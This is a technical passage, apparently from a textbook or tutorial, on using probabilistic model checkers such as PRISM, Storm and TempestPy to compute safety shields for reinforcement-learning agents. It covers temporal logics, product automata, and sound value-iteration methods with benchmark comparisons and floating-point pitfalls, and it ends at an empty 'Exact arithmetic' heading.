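Nobody can list a million states by hand. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, name several languages that describe large models concisely, among them the widely used PRISM language. A PRISM model consists of variables and commands. The crossing needs one variable and three commands:

```
mdp
module crossing
  x : [0..2] init 0;    // 0 = at A, 1 = goal, 2 = crash
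  [rush]  x=0 -> 0.9:(x'=1) + 0.1:(x'=2);
  [creep] x=0 -> 0.1:(x'=1) + 0.01:(x'=2) + 0.89:(x'=0);
  [stay]  x>0 -> true;
endmodule
label "crash" = (x=2);
```

Each command has an action name, a condition under which the action is available, and a probability for each outcome, where x' is the value of x after the step. Two commands have the condition x=0, so the agent has a choice at A.

The tool starts from the initial state, applies every available command and stores each resulting state that is not already stored. It repeats this for the new states until no more appear. The set of stored states can be much smaller than the number of combinations of variable values. For example, a robot on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with 100 battery levels has a million combinations. If the battery starts full and every move uses one unit, the robot cannot be far from its starting point with a full battery,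 so the tool never creates those states.

### Writing the property in PCTL or LTL

Formulas in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describe states. The main operator, P, compares the probability of an event with a bound. For example, P≥0.9 [F≤20 goal] requires a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching the goal within 20 steps. In an MDP this probability depends on the policy, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the formula as true only if every policy meets the bound.

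This definition suits a designer who wants to verify a system whatever its controller does, but it is too strict for a shield. At the crossing, P≤0.095 [F crash] is false because rushing leads to a crash with probability 0.1, even though always creeping meets the bound. A shield designer therefore uses the query Pmin=? [F crash], which returns the minimum risk, 1/11. The query Pmax=? [F crash] returns the risk under the worst policy, 0.1, and if that risk is acceptable, the agent needs no shield.

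PCTL formulas can contain other PCTL formulas. Pranger (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, gives an example from a communication protocol: if the probability of losing a message completely within two steps is at least 0.1, then the probability of ever delivering it is below 0.9. The model checker evaluates such a formula from the innermost part outwards, marking the states in which each part is true.

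Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes whole runs. Its operators include F, G and U, as well as X ("in the next step"), and one can nest them freely. The rule that an alarm must not sound three steps in a row becomes

G ¬(alarm ∧ X alarm ∧ X X alarm),

where ∧ means "and". In PCTL, each temporal operator needs its own P, so one cannot write this event directly inside a single P. Alshiekh and colleagues use LTL for the valve of their hot-water tank. Their formula for closing it is

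G ((open ∧ X close) → (X X close ∧ X X X close)).

If the valve is open now and closed in the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that, so that it is closed for three seconds in total.

The safety fragment of LTL contains the formulas that express safety properties. It includes G(alarm → X reset), which requires someone to reset the machine in the step after every alarm. It does not include G(alarm → F reset), which only requires a reset eventually, because no finite run can violate that formula. Alshiekh and colleagues note that known methods can check whether an LTL formula is a safety property and convert it into an automaton.

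### From the formula to an automaton

An automaton is a machine that reads a run one step at a time and stores only the information needed to check the formula. For the alarm rule, it needs three states to count consecutive alarms (0, 1 or 2) and a failure state that it never leaves.

| Current state | Next state if the alarm is silent | Next state if the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
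| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | failure |
| failure | failure | failure |

The automaton is deterministic, so each pair of state and input has exactly one next state. A run violates the rule exactly when the automaton reaches the failure state. Alshiekh and colleagues use a four-state automaton in one of their grid worlds for a similar rule, which forbids a robot from staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps.

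For a safety property, the tool only needs to consider whether a run reaches the failure state. Formulas outside the safety fragment need a more complicated automaton, because no single step determines whether a run satisfies them. For general LTL, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects a run according to the states that recur forever. The tool must then find the end components of the combined model, which are the sets of states and actions within which a policy can remain forever.

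### The product model

The tool combines the MDP and the automaton into a product model. Each state of the product is a pair (s,q), where s is a state of the MDP and q is a state of the automaton. If the agent takes action a, the product moves to (s',q') with probability P(s,a,s'), where q' is the state the automaton enters after reading the label of s'. Since the automaton is deterministic, each run of the MDP corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. The lowest probability of breaking the rule therefore equals the lowest probability of reaching the failure state, and computing it is an ordinary reachability problem.

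In this example, a machine can run slow or fast in each step, and its alarm sounds with probability 0.1 if it runs slow and 0.5 if it runs fast. The MDP has two states, "quiet" and "alarm", which record whether the alarm sounded in the last step. Only three of the six combinations of state and counter value can occur, because the counter is always 0 in "quiet" and 1 or 2 in "alarm". The recursion from the previous section gives the following risks over the next three steps.

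| State of the product | Risk of running slow | Risk of running fast | Allowed if the limit is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet, counter 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | slow, fast |
| alarm, counter 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | slow, fast |
| alarm, counter 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | slow |

Suppose the machine runs fast when the counter is 1. With probability 0.5, the alarm sounds again and the counter rises to 2, after which the lowest risk over the remaining two steps is 0.1. Otherwise, the counter returns to 0 and the risk is 0, because two steps are too few for three alarms. The risk of running fast is therefore 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05.

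The MDP is in the state "alarm" in both the second and the third row, but the shield allows different actions in each. A table that maps the original states to allowed actions could not represent this shield, so the shield has to update the counter while the machine runs and look up the pair.

The learning agent should observe the counter too. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner receives the shield's state along with the environment's. The product is an ordinary MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges with the shield in place. An agent that observed only "alarm" could not tell why "fast" was sometimes available and sometimes not. For an invariance such as "never crash", the automaton has only one state besides the failure state, so the agent needs no extra information.

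A counter with three values can at most triple the model, so an MDP with a million states can grow to three million live states (those with no violation so far). All runs that have broken the rule can share one failure state. The model can triple if the alarm depends on the action, for example if it sounds whenever a robot reverses. The robot can then arrive at the same place after zero, one or two alarms in a row, and the automaton must read actions as well as states. If each state determines whether the alarm is on, as in the machine example, there are at most two million live states. When several rules apply, their growth factors multiply. The valve rules of the water tank need six automaton states, so combining them with the alarm rule could make the model up to 18 times as large as the original.

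### States with zero risk

Before solving any equations, the tool looks for states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1. For a shield, the most useful of these sets is the zero-risk set, which contains the states from which some policy avoids the bad states with certainty. A program finds it by deletion:

1. Start with the set Z of all states that are not bad.
2. Delete from Z every state that has no action whose possible next states all lie in Z.
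3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.

Every remaining state has an action that is certain to keep the agent in Z. Z contains no bad states, so an agent that always chooses such actions never reaches one.

Conversely, every deleted state has a positive risk under any policy. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the model. From a state deleted in the first round, every action leads to a bad state with probability at least p. From a state deleted in the second round, every action leads with probability at least p to a bad state or to one deleted in the first round, so the risk is at least p². By the same argument, the risk from a state deleted in round n is at least pⁿ.

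The algorithm considers which transitions are possible and ignores how probable they are. Baier and colleagues note that this holds for qualitative questions about MDPs in general, such as whether some policy reaches a goal with probability 1. At the crossing, raising the crash probability of one creep from 0.01 to 0.012 changes which action is safer but not the zero-risk set. The set can change only if a possible outcome becomes impossible or an impossible one becomes possible.

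Checking every state in every round would be slow, because a round may delete only one state. A faster program works backwards from each deleted state, removing every action that can lead there and then deleting any state left with no actions. It removes each action at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of transitions. The million-state model in the previous section has about 12 million transitions, so this takes as much work as one round of the risk recursion.

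A backward search from Z also identifies the states with a risk of exactly 1, which are those from which the agent cannot reach Z without passing through a bad state. If every step carries an unavoidable risk, Z is empty and the risk is 1 everywhere.

The search also determines the value at the goal, which the Bellman equation leaves undetermined. The goal belongs to Z, so the tool sets its value to 0. The crash has the value 1, and only the value at A is still unknown.

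### The shield for absolute safety

Once the program has found Z, it can construct the shield for absolute safety by allowing, in each state of Z, exactly those actions whose possible next states all lie in Z. Alshiekh and colleagues construct the same shield by solving a game in which the environment may choose any outcome the model permits, and the agent wins if it never reaches the failure state. Z is the winning region of this game, the set of states from which the agent can force a win. Brorholt and co-authors compute their grid-based shields by solving a game of the same kind.

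The water tank example shows how the deletions spread backwards. The tank holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to one litre per second flows out, and while the valve is open, one to two litres per second flow in. Alshiekh and colleagues divide the water level into 100 intervals. Combining these with the six automaton states and adding two special end states gives a product with 602 states.

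Suppose the tank contains one litre and the valve has to stay closed for one more second. The only permitted action may empty the tank, so the program deletes this state. It then deletes the state with two litres and two more seconds of waiting, because that state can lead to the first. If the tank contains three litres and the valve is open but may now close, closing it can lead to the state with two litres, so the shield forbids closing. The program keeps the state with three litres because the agent can still leave the valve open. The shield therefore keeps the valve open until the level reaches four litres. It also forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add six litres.

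This shield restricts the agent no more than necessary, because it blocks only actions that can lead to a deleted state, where no policy can rule out a violation. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proves more generally that at most one correct pre-shield interferes with every agent as little as any correct shield does. Post-shields with this property can differ only in their choice of replacement action.

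The guarantee depends on the model listing every possible transition. If water flowed into the real tank at three litres per second, a rate the model omits, the tank could overflow despite the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside their model as a win for the agent, so the shield is not designed to handle it.

Absolute safety can also be very restrictive. Suppose an accident requires ten slips in a row, each with probability 0.01, and the agent has no action that rules them out. The risk is then 10⁻²⁰, but the algorithm deletes the state just as it would if the risk were one half.

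### The crossing with a "wait" action

In the original crossing, the program deletes A in the first round, and the shield allows no action there. Suppose the designer adds a third action, "wait", which leaves the agent at A with certainty. Because "wait" cannot leave Z, Z now consists of A and the goal. The shield allows only {wait} at A, which keeps the agent safe but prevents it from ever crossing.

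The minimum risk V_min(A) falls from 1/11 to 0, and Q_min(A, creep) falls from 1/11 to 0.01. If the agent is still at A after one creep, its safest option is now to wait forever, so only the first creep adds risk. Q_min(A, rush) stays at 0.1.

At the crossing, no shield can guarantee both safety and arrival, because every way of reaching the goal carries some risk. Even when safe arrival is possible, there may be no least restrictive shield. If "creep" never caused a crash and always reached the goal at once, a shield that allowed unlimited waiting would still not ensure arrival. A shield that forced the agent to creep after five waits would ensure it, but so would one that allowed six, and it would interfere less. Any limit can be raised in the same way, so no shield that ensures arrival is the least restrictive. Cano Córdoba notes more generally that a correct shield with the least interference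 may not exist even if correct agents do.

### From state values to action values

The tool solves the Bellman equation numerically for the states that remain after the graph search, as the next section describes. If the property has a step limit, the tool instead runs the recursion from the previous section for that many steps. A normal query returns the value of the initial state, or the values of all states on request. A shield also needs Q_min(s,a) for every action.

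Applying the Bellman equation once more to the final values of V_min gives the value of each action. Pranger observes that value iteration already computes a value for each action in every round before it selects the best one, so a tool only has to keep these values.

His lecture slides include the printed output for a robot on a grid next to a strip of lava. The shield allows a move only if the risk of stepping onto lava within two steps is at most 0.05. In the row beside the lava, the only allowed move is away from it, with a risk of 0.0318. One row further away, the robot may move in any direction, with a risk of 0.0273 for moving towards the lava and 0.0009 for any other move. Beyond that row, every move has zero risk over two steps.

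Until recently, users had to connect a model checker's output to a learning program themselves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) reports that PRISM can compute optimal policies but has no built-in way to export a policy that allows several actions in a state, as a shield requires. The paper's Python library, TempestPy, runs on top of Storm. The user supplies a PRISM file, a query such as `Pmin=? [F≤15 "unsafe"]` and a threshold. The library computes and stores the risk of every action once, then compares the stored risks with the threshold to find the allowed actions.

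The user must also write a function that converts what the agent observes into values for the PRISM variables. This is easy if the agent observes its own coordinates, but takes more work if the shield depends on the past. Pranger and Könighofer define their shields for PCTL properties. For the alarm rule, the user would therefore add the counter to the PRISM file as a variable and ask for the probability that it reaches 3. The conversion function would then have to count the alarms during the run.

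TempestPy also accepts stochastic games, in which chance decides some outcomes and an opponent decides others. If a designer knows how often a robot's wheels slip but not how a nearby person will move, the designer can assign probabilities to the slips and model the person as the opponent. TempestPy then computes the lowest risk that the robot can guarantee however the person moves.

### Cost, and what the procedure adds

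According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the complexity of the whole procedure is polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The double exponential comes from building a deterministic automaton for LTL. Properties such as F crash or ¬crash U goal need no automaton, so their complexity is linear in the length of the formula.

The size of the automaton depends on what it must record about past steps. To forbid n alarms in a row, it needs only n live states. The rule "whenever the sensor reports a fault, the valve is closed exactly ten steps later" is about as simple to state, but it needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, live states, because the automaton must record which of the last ten steps had a fault. A delay of 20 steps needs about a million. The product of such an automaton with a large MDP can exceed the memory of any computer.

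"Polynomial in the size of the MDP" refers to the number of states, not the length of the PRISM file. A file can declare ten variables with ten values each in ten lines, but the resulting MDP can have 10¹⁰ states. Hensel and colleagues list three possible results of model checking: the property holds, the property is violated, or the checker runs out of time or memory.

For a property such as "no crash within 20 steps", a model checker adds little to a hand-written Bellman recursion, because it needs no automaton and performs the same arithmetic. For an unlimited horizon, its graph search also finds the states where the probability is exactly zero or one. For rules about the past, a model checker that supports LTL derives the extra memory from the formula.

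The designer can still write the wrong formula. If they left out the last part of the valve rule, X X X close, the tool would compute a shield that correctly enforces a minimum of two seconds instead of three. Checking a few short runs by hand against the automaton is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

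## Computing safety probabilities without a step limit

Without a step limit, there is no last step from which the risk recursion could start. After the graph search, a model checker knows that the risk is 0 in the zero-risk set and 1 in the bad states. It must find all other risks by solving the Bellman equation. At the original crossing, A is the only undecided state, and its equation is

x = min(0.1, 0.01 + 0.89x),

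where 0.1 is the risk of rushing and 0.01 + 0.89x is the risk of creeping. This equation is easy to solve by hand because it has one unknown and two actions. A model with a million undecided states has a million such equations, and most of them depend on one another.

### Three solvers

Value iteration starts with 0 in every undecided state and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. At the crossing it produces 0.01, 0.0189, 0.0268 and so on, which are the probabilities of a crash within one, two and three steps. These values approach 1/11 but never reach it, because a crash can still happen after any finite number of steps.

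Policy iteration starts with any complete policy, computes its risk in every state, and then checks whether a different action would be safer if the agent followed the old policy afterwards. Suppose the first policy at the crossing is to rush, with a risk of 0.1. Creeping once and then rushing has a risk of 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.099, so the algorithm switches to creeping. To evaluate the new policy, it solves x = 0.01 + 0.89x and gets 1/11. Rushing is riskier, so the algorithm stops. It always stops because there are finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, and every switch lowers the risk in at least one state without raising it in any other.

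Linear programming replaces the minimum in the Bellman equation with one inequality per action. For the crossing, the program is to maximise x subject to

x ≤ 0.1 and x ≤ 0.01 + 0.89x.

The second inequality is equivalent to x ≤ 1/11, so the largest permitted x is 1/11. In general, the program has one unknown per undecided state and maximises the sum of the unknowns. Numbers that satisfy all the inequalities never exceed the true minimal risks, so the largest such numbers are the minimal risks. For a model with a million undecided states and four actions in each, the program has a million unknowns and four million inequalities.

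The three methods also give different bounds if they are stopped early. The agent could follow any policy that policy iteration evaluates, so that policy's exact risk is an upper bound on V_min. The values from value iteration and the feasible points of the linear program are lower bounds. A shield that treats a lower bound as the true risk may allow an action that is too dangerous.

### Why the usual stopping rule fails

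Most implementations of value iteration used to stop when one more step changed every value by less than a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, value iteration at the crossing stops at step 21 with a value of 0.083, but the true risk is 0.091. If the designer's limit were 0.085, the shield would wrongly allow creeping.

The rule fails because the remaining changes can add up to a large amount even when one iteration's change is small. At the crossing, each change is 0.89 times the previous one, so the remaining changes add up to 0.89/0.11, or about eight, times the last one. This factor is much larger in slower models. If the designer models the crossing with steps a thousand times shorter, one creep reaches the goal with probability 0.0001, crashes with probability 0.00001 and otherwise leaves the agent at A. The risk of always creeping is still 1/11, but the first iteration changes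 the value by only 0.00001, so value iteration stops there and returns 0.00001 as the risk.

Stopping value iteration early can also select the wrong action. At the altered crossing, where a single creep causes a crash with probability 0.012, the rule stops at step 22. Creeping then has a computed risk of 0.0993 and appears safer than rushing, but its true risk is 0.107 if the agent keeps creeping.

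A stricter threshold can reduce the error in a particular model, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate result. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, tested a small MDP in which the highest probability of reaching a target is exactly 0.75. PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and 0.7497 with 10⁻⁸. Such an underestimate is harmless if the target is a safe arrival, because it makes the system look slightly more dangerous than it is, but underestimating a risk makes the system look safer than it is.

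Deciding when to stop iterating is easier in reinforcement learning because its algorithms usually discount the future, multiplying each later reward by a further factor such as 0.99. Each Bellman step then multiplies the error by at most that factor, so the size of the last change gives an upper bound on the remaining error. Safety probabilities are not discounted, because a crash after a thousand steps counts as much as a crash now.

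A shield therefore needs a sound upper bound on risk, meaning one that is provably at or above the true value. Several versions of value iteration compute such a bound.

### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege proposed interval iteration, which runs value iteration twice, starting once with 0 in every undecided state and once with 1. As in the recursion with a step limit, if the starting values are lower bounds on the risk, all later values are too, and the same holds for upper bounds.

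| Step | Lower bound at A | Upper bound at A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |
| 2 | 0.0189 | 0.0990 |
| 8 | 0.0551 | 0.0949 |
| 21 | 0.0830 | 0.0918 |
| 24 | 0.0854 | 0.0915 |
| 40 | 0.0900 | 0.0910 |

The first upper bound is 0.1 because rushing guarantees that risk. The distance between the bounds is then multiplied by 0.89 at each step. At step 21, where the usual rule would have stopped the iteration, the bounds are still almost 0.009 apart.

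A model checker that needs a single number iterates until the bounds are close enough and returns their midpoint. A shield should use the upper bound instead, since the midpoint may underestimate the risk. It can also stop sooner, because it only has to determine whether each action's risk exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.095, the upper bound is low enough at step 8 to show that creeping is acceptable, while with a limit of 0.085, the lower bound is high enough at step 24 to show that it is not. This takes longer the closer the limit is to the true risk, and if they are equal, the iteration may never determine whether the action is acceptable.

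Interval iteration can be slow. In Quatmann and Katoen's example, it gave the correct answer in both PRISM and Storm, but each tool needed about 300,000 iterations.

### Sound value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen's own method, sound value iteration, reaches such answers faster by using the repetition in a model. For each undecided state, it computes the probability x that the agent crashes within k steps and the probability y that the agent is still in an undecided state after k steps. The total risk is x plus y times the average risk of the undecided states where the agent may be at that point.

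Those later risks are unknown, but they can be bounded by a short argument. Take a fixed policy and let u be the highest risk of any undecided state. In the state with that risk,

u ≤ x + y·u, and therefore u ≤ x/(1 − y).

The largest value of x/(1 − y) among the undecided states is an upper bound on all their risks, and the smallest is a lower bound. At the crossing, one creep gives x = 0.01 and y = 0.89, so x/(1 − y) = 0.01/0.11 = 1/11. There is only one undecided state, so the bounds are equal and the algorithm finds the exact risk after one step.

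Quatmann and Katoen ran the algorithm on a chain with three undecided states. The probabilities of reaching the target from these states within three steps are 0.00003, 0.003 and 0.3, and the probabilities of remaining undecided are 0.99996, 0.996 and 0.6. Dividing the probability of reaching the target by the probability of no longer being undecided gives 0.75 in all three states, so the algorithm again finds the exact answer, even for the first state, which is very unlikely to reach the target in three steps.

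*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) gives a similar comparison for a state that the system leaves with probability 0.02 per step. Interval iteration needs 682 iterations to reach a precision of 10⁻⁶, and sound value iteration needs one.

When the agent has several actions, x and y are computed for the policy the algorithm has built so far, which may not be the safest. In the altered crossing, for example, sound value iteration first chooses creeping, the action most likely to leave the outcome undecided, and gets x = 0.012 and y = 0.888. The quotient, 0.107, is a valid upper bound because an agent that always creeps has exactly that risk. It is not a valid lower bound, because rushing has a risk of only 0.1.

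Quatmann and Katoen therefore compute a decision value, the point at which a different action would become better. Creeping is at least as good as rushing only if the risk l after the first step satisfies 0.012 + 0.888·l ≤ 0.1, so l can be at most 0.0991. The algorithm does not raise the lower bound above this number. In the second step, using 0.0991 for the undecided part, creeping twice gives 0.1008, so the algorithm switches to rushing. Rushing leaves nothing undecided, and the algorithm returns exactly 0.1. Quatmann and Katoen describe the procedure for maximal probabilities and note that it works similarly for minimal ones.

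On 130 benchmark instances, sound value iteration was about 20 per cent faster on average than interval iteration. The small examples show large savings because they are highly repetitive, unlike many realistic models.

### Optimistic value iteration

Ordinary value iteration often produces a good answer long before anyone can prove that it is good. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) therefore guess an upper bound slightly above the current values and try to prove it with one Bellman step. If the step raises none of the guessed values, they form a valid upper bound.

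This follows from applying the Bellman equation repeatedly to both the guess and a second table that starts at 0, below the guess. Larger inputs never give smaller results, so the second table stays at or below the guessed one, and the guessed one never rises above its starting values because its first step did not raise it. The second table converges to V_min, so V_min is at or below the guess.

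*Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2022) describes a version that halves the stopping threshold after each failed guess. Suppose a designer wants an upper bound at most 0.001 above the true risk at the crossing, and starts with a threshold of 0.001.

| Threshold | Step where value iteration stops | Value | Guess | After one Bellman step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
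| 0.001 | 21 | 0.08304 | 0.08404 | 0.08480, higher |
| 0.0005 | 27 | 0.08700 | 0.08800 | 0.08832, higher |
| 0.00025 | 33 | 0.08897 | 0.08997 | 0.09007, higher |
| 0.000125 | 39 | 0.089943 | 0.090943 | 0.090940, lower |

The first three guesses lie below 1/11, and the Bellman step raises them. The fourth guess lies above 1/11, and the step lowers it, which proves that 0.090943 is an upper bound. In larger models, a step may raise the guess in some states and lower it in others. The algorithm then applies more steps to the guess before discarding it.

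Guessing can also narrow both bounds. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tests whether a guessed value is too high or too low. With one undecided state, each test at least halves the interval. If the risk at the crossing is known to lie between 0 and 0.1, the first guess can be 0.05. A Bellman step raises this to 0.0545, so 0.05 is a lower bound. Testing 0.075, 0.0875 and 0.09375 the same way narrows the interval to between 0.0875 and 0.09375.

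### Zero-risk states and end components

Interval iteration gets stuck if the agent can postpone a decision forever. Add the action "wait" to the original crossing, and the equation at A becomes

x = min(0.1, 0.01 + 0.89x, x).

Every number from 0 to 1/11 satisfies the equation. The true risk is 0, because the agent can wait forever. Value iteration from below stays at 0 and value iteration from above stops falling at 1/11, so the bounds never meet and the algorithm never terminates.

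Policy iteration and linear programming can go wrong in the same way. If policy iteration starts with rushing, it switches to creeping, which has a risk of 1/11. Waiting once and then creeping has the same risk, so the algorithm finds no improvement and stops. In the linear program, waiting adds the inequality x ≤ x, which excludes nothing, so the maximum is still 1/11.

This upper bound is valid but far too cautious. A shield using it would compute a risk of 0.01 + 0.89/11 = 0.091 for creeping instead of the true 0.01. Using the graph search to fix all zero-risk states at 0 first avoids this error. State A then has the value 0 from the start, and every method gives 0.01 for creeping.

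For minimal risk, fixing the values of the zero-risk states at 0 is always enough to make the solution of the Bellman equation unique. Uniqueness can fail only because of end components, where a policy can remain forever. If an end component contains no bad state, an agent that stays in it never reaches one, so all of its states are zero-risk states. The remaining undecided states therefore contain no end component, and whatever the agent does, it eventually reaches a zero-risk state or a bad state.

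For the highest probability of reaching a target, the graph search doesn't remove the difficulty. At the crossing with "wait", the best probability of arriving safely satisfies

r = max(0.9, 0.1 + 0.89r, r).

The correct solution is 10/11, which the agent achieves by creeping until it arrives or crashes. But every number from 10/11 to 1 satisfies the equation, and value iteration started at 1 stays there. The graph search leaves state A undecided because arrival from A is neither impossible nor certain.

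The usual solution is to collapse end components. The tool merges all the states of an end component into one and keeps only the actions that can leave it. If the agent could walk back and forth between A and a lay-by B without risk, the tool would merge A and B. The merged state has the same best probability as A and B, because the agent can walk to whichever offers the better way out. At the crossing, collapsing deletes only "wait", and the equation then has the single solution 10/11. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) collapses end components for the same reason in its bounded iteration for uncertain transition probabilities.

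Collapsing end components works because one agent controls every choice. In games, an opponent may control some of the exits, so states in the same end component can have different values. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) gives the first correct stopping rule for games in which both players move at the same time. Of two earlier published rules, one could return an upper bound below the true value, and the other might never stop when the game had end components.

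### Worst-case running time

In theory, linear programming is the fastest of the three methods. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) explains that linear programming solves MDPs in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of bits needed to write the probabilities. Value iteration and policy iteration can take exponential time when there is no discount.

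Value iteration can be very slow on a long corridor where each step forward succeeds with probability one half and otherwise sends the agent back to the start. Passing 50 states in a row takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps on average. The bounds of interval iteration can only meet once the agent has probably left the corridor, so the algorithm needs a similar number of rounds for a model with about 50 states.

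Littman and colleagues describe a family of examples by Melekopoglou and Condon for a version of policy iteration that changes the action in only one state at a time. With N states, the algorithm goes through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies before it finds the best one, which is about 3 × 10¹⁴ policies for N = 100. The algorithm is minimizing a risk in these examples, namely the probability that the agent passes through a particular state. A graph search would solve them immediately, because the minimal risk is 0 wherever the agent has a real choice. Ordinary policy iteration, which can change the actions in all states at once, doesn't need exponentially many steps on these examples, but it does on others.

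The amount of computation in each round also matters. Littman and colleagues estimate that evaluating a policy by solving its equations directly takes about N³ operations, or 10¹⁸ for a million states. One round of value iteration on the million-state model from the earlier section takes only 12 million multiplications. However, policy iteration usually needs few rounds, and solvers that exploit the many zeros in a transition table need far fewer than N³ operations per round. A designer therefore cannot choose between the methods from worst-case results alone.

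### The 2026 comparison

*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, March 2026) is the most thorough comparison of the three methods. It uses two independently written model checkers, Storm and mcsta, and ten linear-programming solvers, with both floating-point and exact arithmetic.

They compared the methods on three sets of benchmarks. The largest contains more than 400 instances from published case studies, grid worlds and models with end components. They selected a varied set of 80 of these for detailed tests. The third set contains 200 other instances from a system that monitors a running machine and computes the risk of letting it continue. Each run had four processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. A result counted as incorrect if it differed from a known reference value by more than 0.1 per cent.

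The following results are for the 80 selected instances.

| Method | Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, usual stopping rule | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration, usual stopping rule | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
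| Linear programming with HiGHS | mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Exact policy iteration | Storm | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Exact value iteration (rational search) | Storm | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Exact linear programming with SoPlex | Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Value iteration with the usual stopping rule was the fastest method, but it gave wrong answers on 6 to 9 per cent of the instances, even with a threshold of one millionth. In Storm, the sound versions avoided these errors and solved at least as many instances. A shield designer has little reason to accept the usual rule, since the safety probabilities are computed only once, before the agent starts.

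No sound version was clearly the best. Hartmanns and colleagues found that switching from Storm to mcsta changed the running time about as much as switching between sound algorithms did. They suggest that earlier reports of a clear advantage over interval iteration may have been due to inefficient implementations or the choice of benchmarks.

Linear programming almost always did worse than the other two methods, despite its better worst-case complexity. The commercial solver Gurobi solved more instances than any other linear-programming solver. Its result in the table comes from a run with almost no preprocessing. In another test on different hardware, Hartmanns and colleagues split each model into groups of mutually reachable states and had the solvers process one group at a time, starting with those that lead to no others. Gurobi then solved 60 of the 80 instances correctly. With a limit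 of ten minutes per instance, it needed about 220 minutes for the whole set, including timeouts. HiGHS, the fastest open-source solver, needed about 278 minutes and solved 56.

Policy iteration worked better when combined with value iteration. A short run of value iteration provides a good first policy, which policy iteration then improves. On the largest benchmark set, this combination and optimistic value iteration both performed well.

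On the monitoring benchmarks, policy iteration and linear programming were clearly better than value iteration, the reverse of the usual order. The models contain many transitions back to the initial state, which slow value iteration in the same way as the corridor, and value iteration gave wrong results on many of them. A safety model with frequent restarts, such as a robot that returns to its charging station after every failed attempt, may have the same structure.

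The order in which states are updated also affects the running time. Value iteration took two to eight times as long when Hartmanns and colleagues shuffled the states. Updating the states nearest the end first worked best, because the new values then reach the earlier states within the same round.

These results apply to shields with some reservations. Only 35 of the 80 instances concern the probability of reaching a set of states, while the other 45 concern expected rewards. All the models fitted into memory, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to build them. Some of the tested linear programs maximise only the value of the initial state, which is enough for an ordinary query but may give values for other states that are too low. A shield must therefore use the version that maximises the sum of the values over all states.

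### Rounding errors

Computers usually store probabilities as floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits, so almost every operation rounds its result. This rounding can make a bound wrong even when the algorithm is sound. The error is tiny at the crossing, but it can become much larger in a model where the agent rarely leaves the undecided states.

Hartmanns and colleagues designed a small MDP on which all the floating-point methods they tested fail. Two corridors of length n lead from a common start, one to a bad state and the other to a goal. In each corridor state the agent can step forward or jump. A step succeeds with probability one half and otherwise returns the agent to the start. A jump leads immediately to the bad state or the goal, each with probability one half. The safest policy is to jump in the state just before the bad state and step forward everywhere else, which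 gives a risk of one third.

For n = 20, the model has about 40 states. Value iteration with the usual rule returned a minimal risk of 0.247, which is dangerously low. Policy iteration in Storm was correct up to n = 20, and the floating-point linear-programming solvers were correct up to lengths between 18 and 34. For longer corridors they generally returned about 0.5, the risk of jumping everywhere. If a solver starts from this policy, stepping forward near the start gains only about 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 20 that is roughly one millionth, Gurobi's default tolerance.

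With stricter tolerances, errors first appear in longer corridors. At 10⁻⁹, Gurobi and HiGHS were correct up to n = 28. This tolerance also removed all incorrect results on the 80 practical instances, where Gurobi had nine at 10⁻³. But Hartmanns and colleagues found that for every tolerance, some corridor is long enough to cause an error.

Policy iteration can also magnify an error in evaluating a single policy. Suppose an evaluation with an error of up to 0.002 returns 0.102 for rushing at the crossing, instead of 0.1. Creeping once then appears to have a risk of 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.102 = 0.1008. The algorithm computes the risk of rushing in the next step as exactly 0.1, because rushing ends the crossing at once. Creeping looks worse, so the algorithm keeps rushing and returns 0.102, which is 0.011 above the true minimum. Hartmanns and colleagues proved that the error in the result can be far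 larger than the error in the evaluation. One remedy is to compute lower and upper bounds on each action's risk and to stop only when one action is certainly better than the others.

With directed rounding, the program rounds every operation up when it computes an upper bound and down when it computes a lower bound, so the bounds remain valid. But they may stop improving before they are close together, once the next improvement is smaller than the last digit the computer stores.

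### Exact arithmetic

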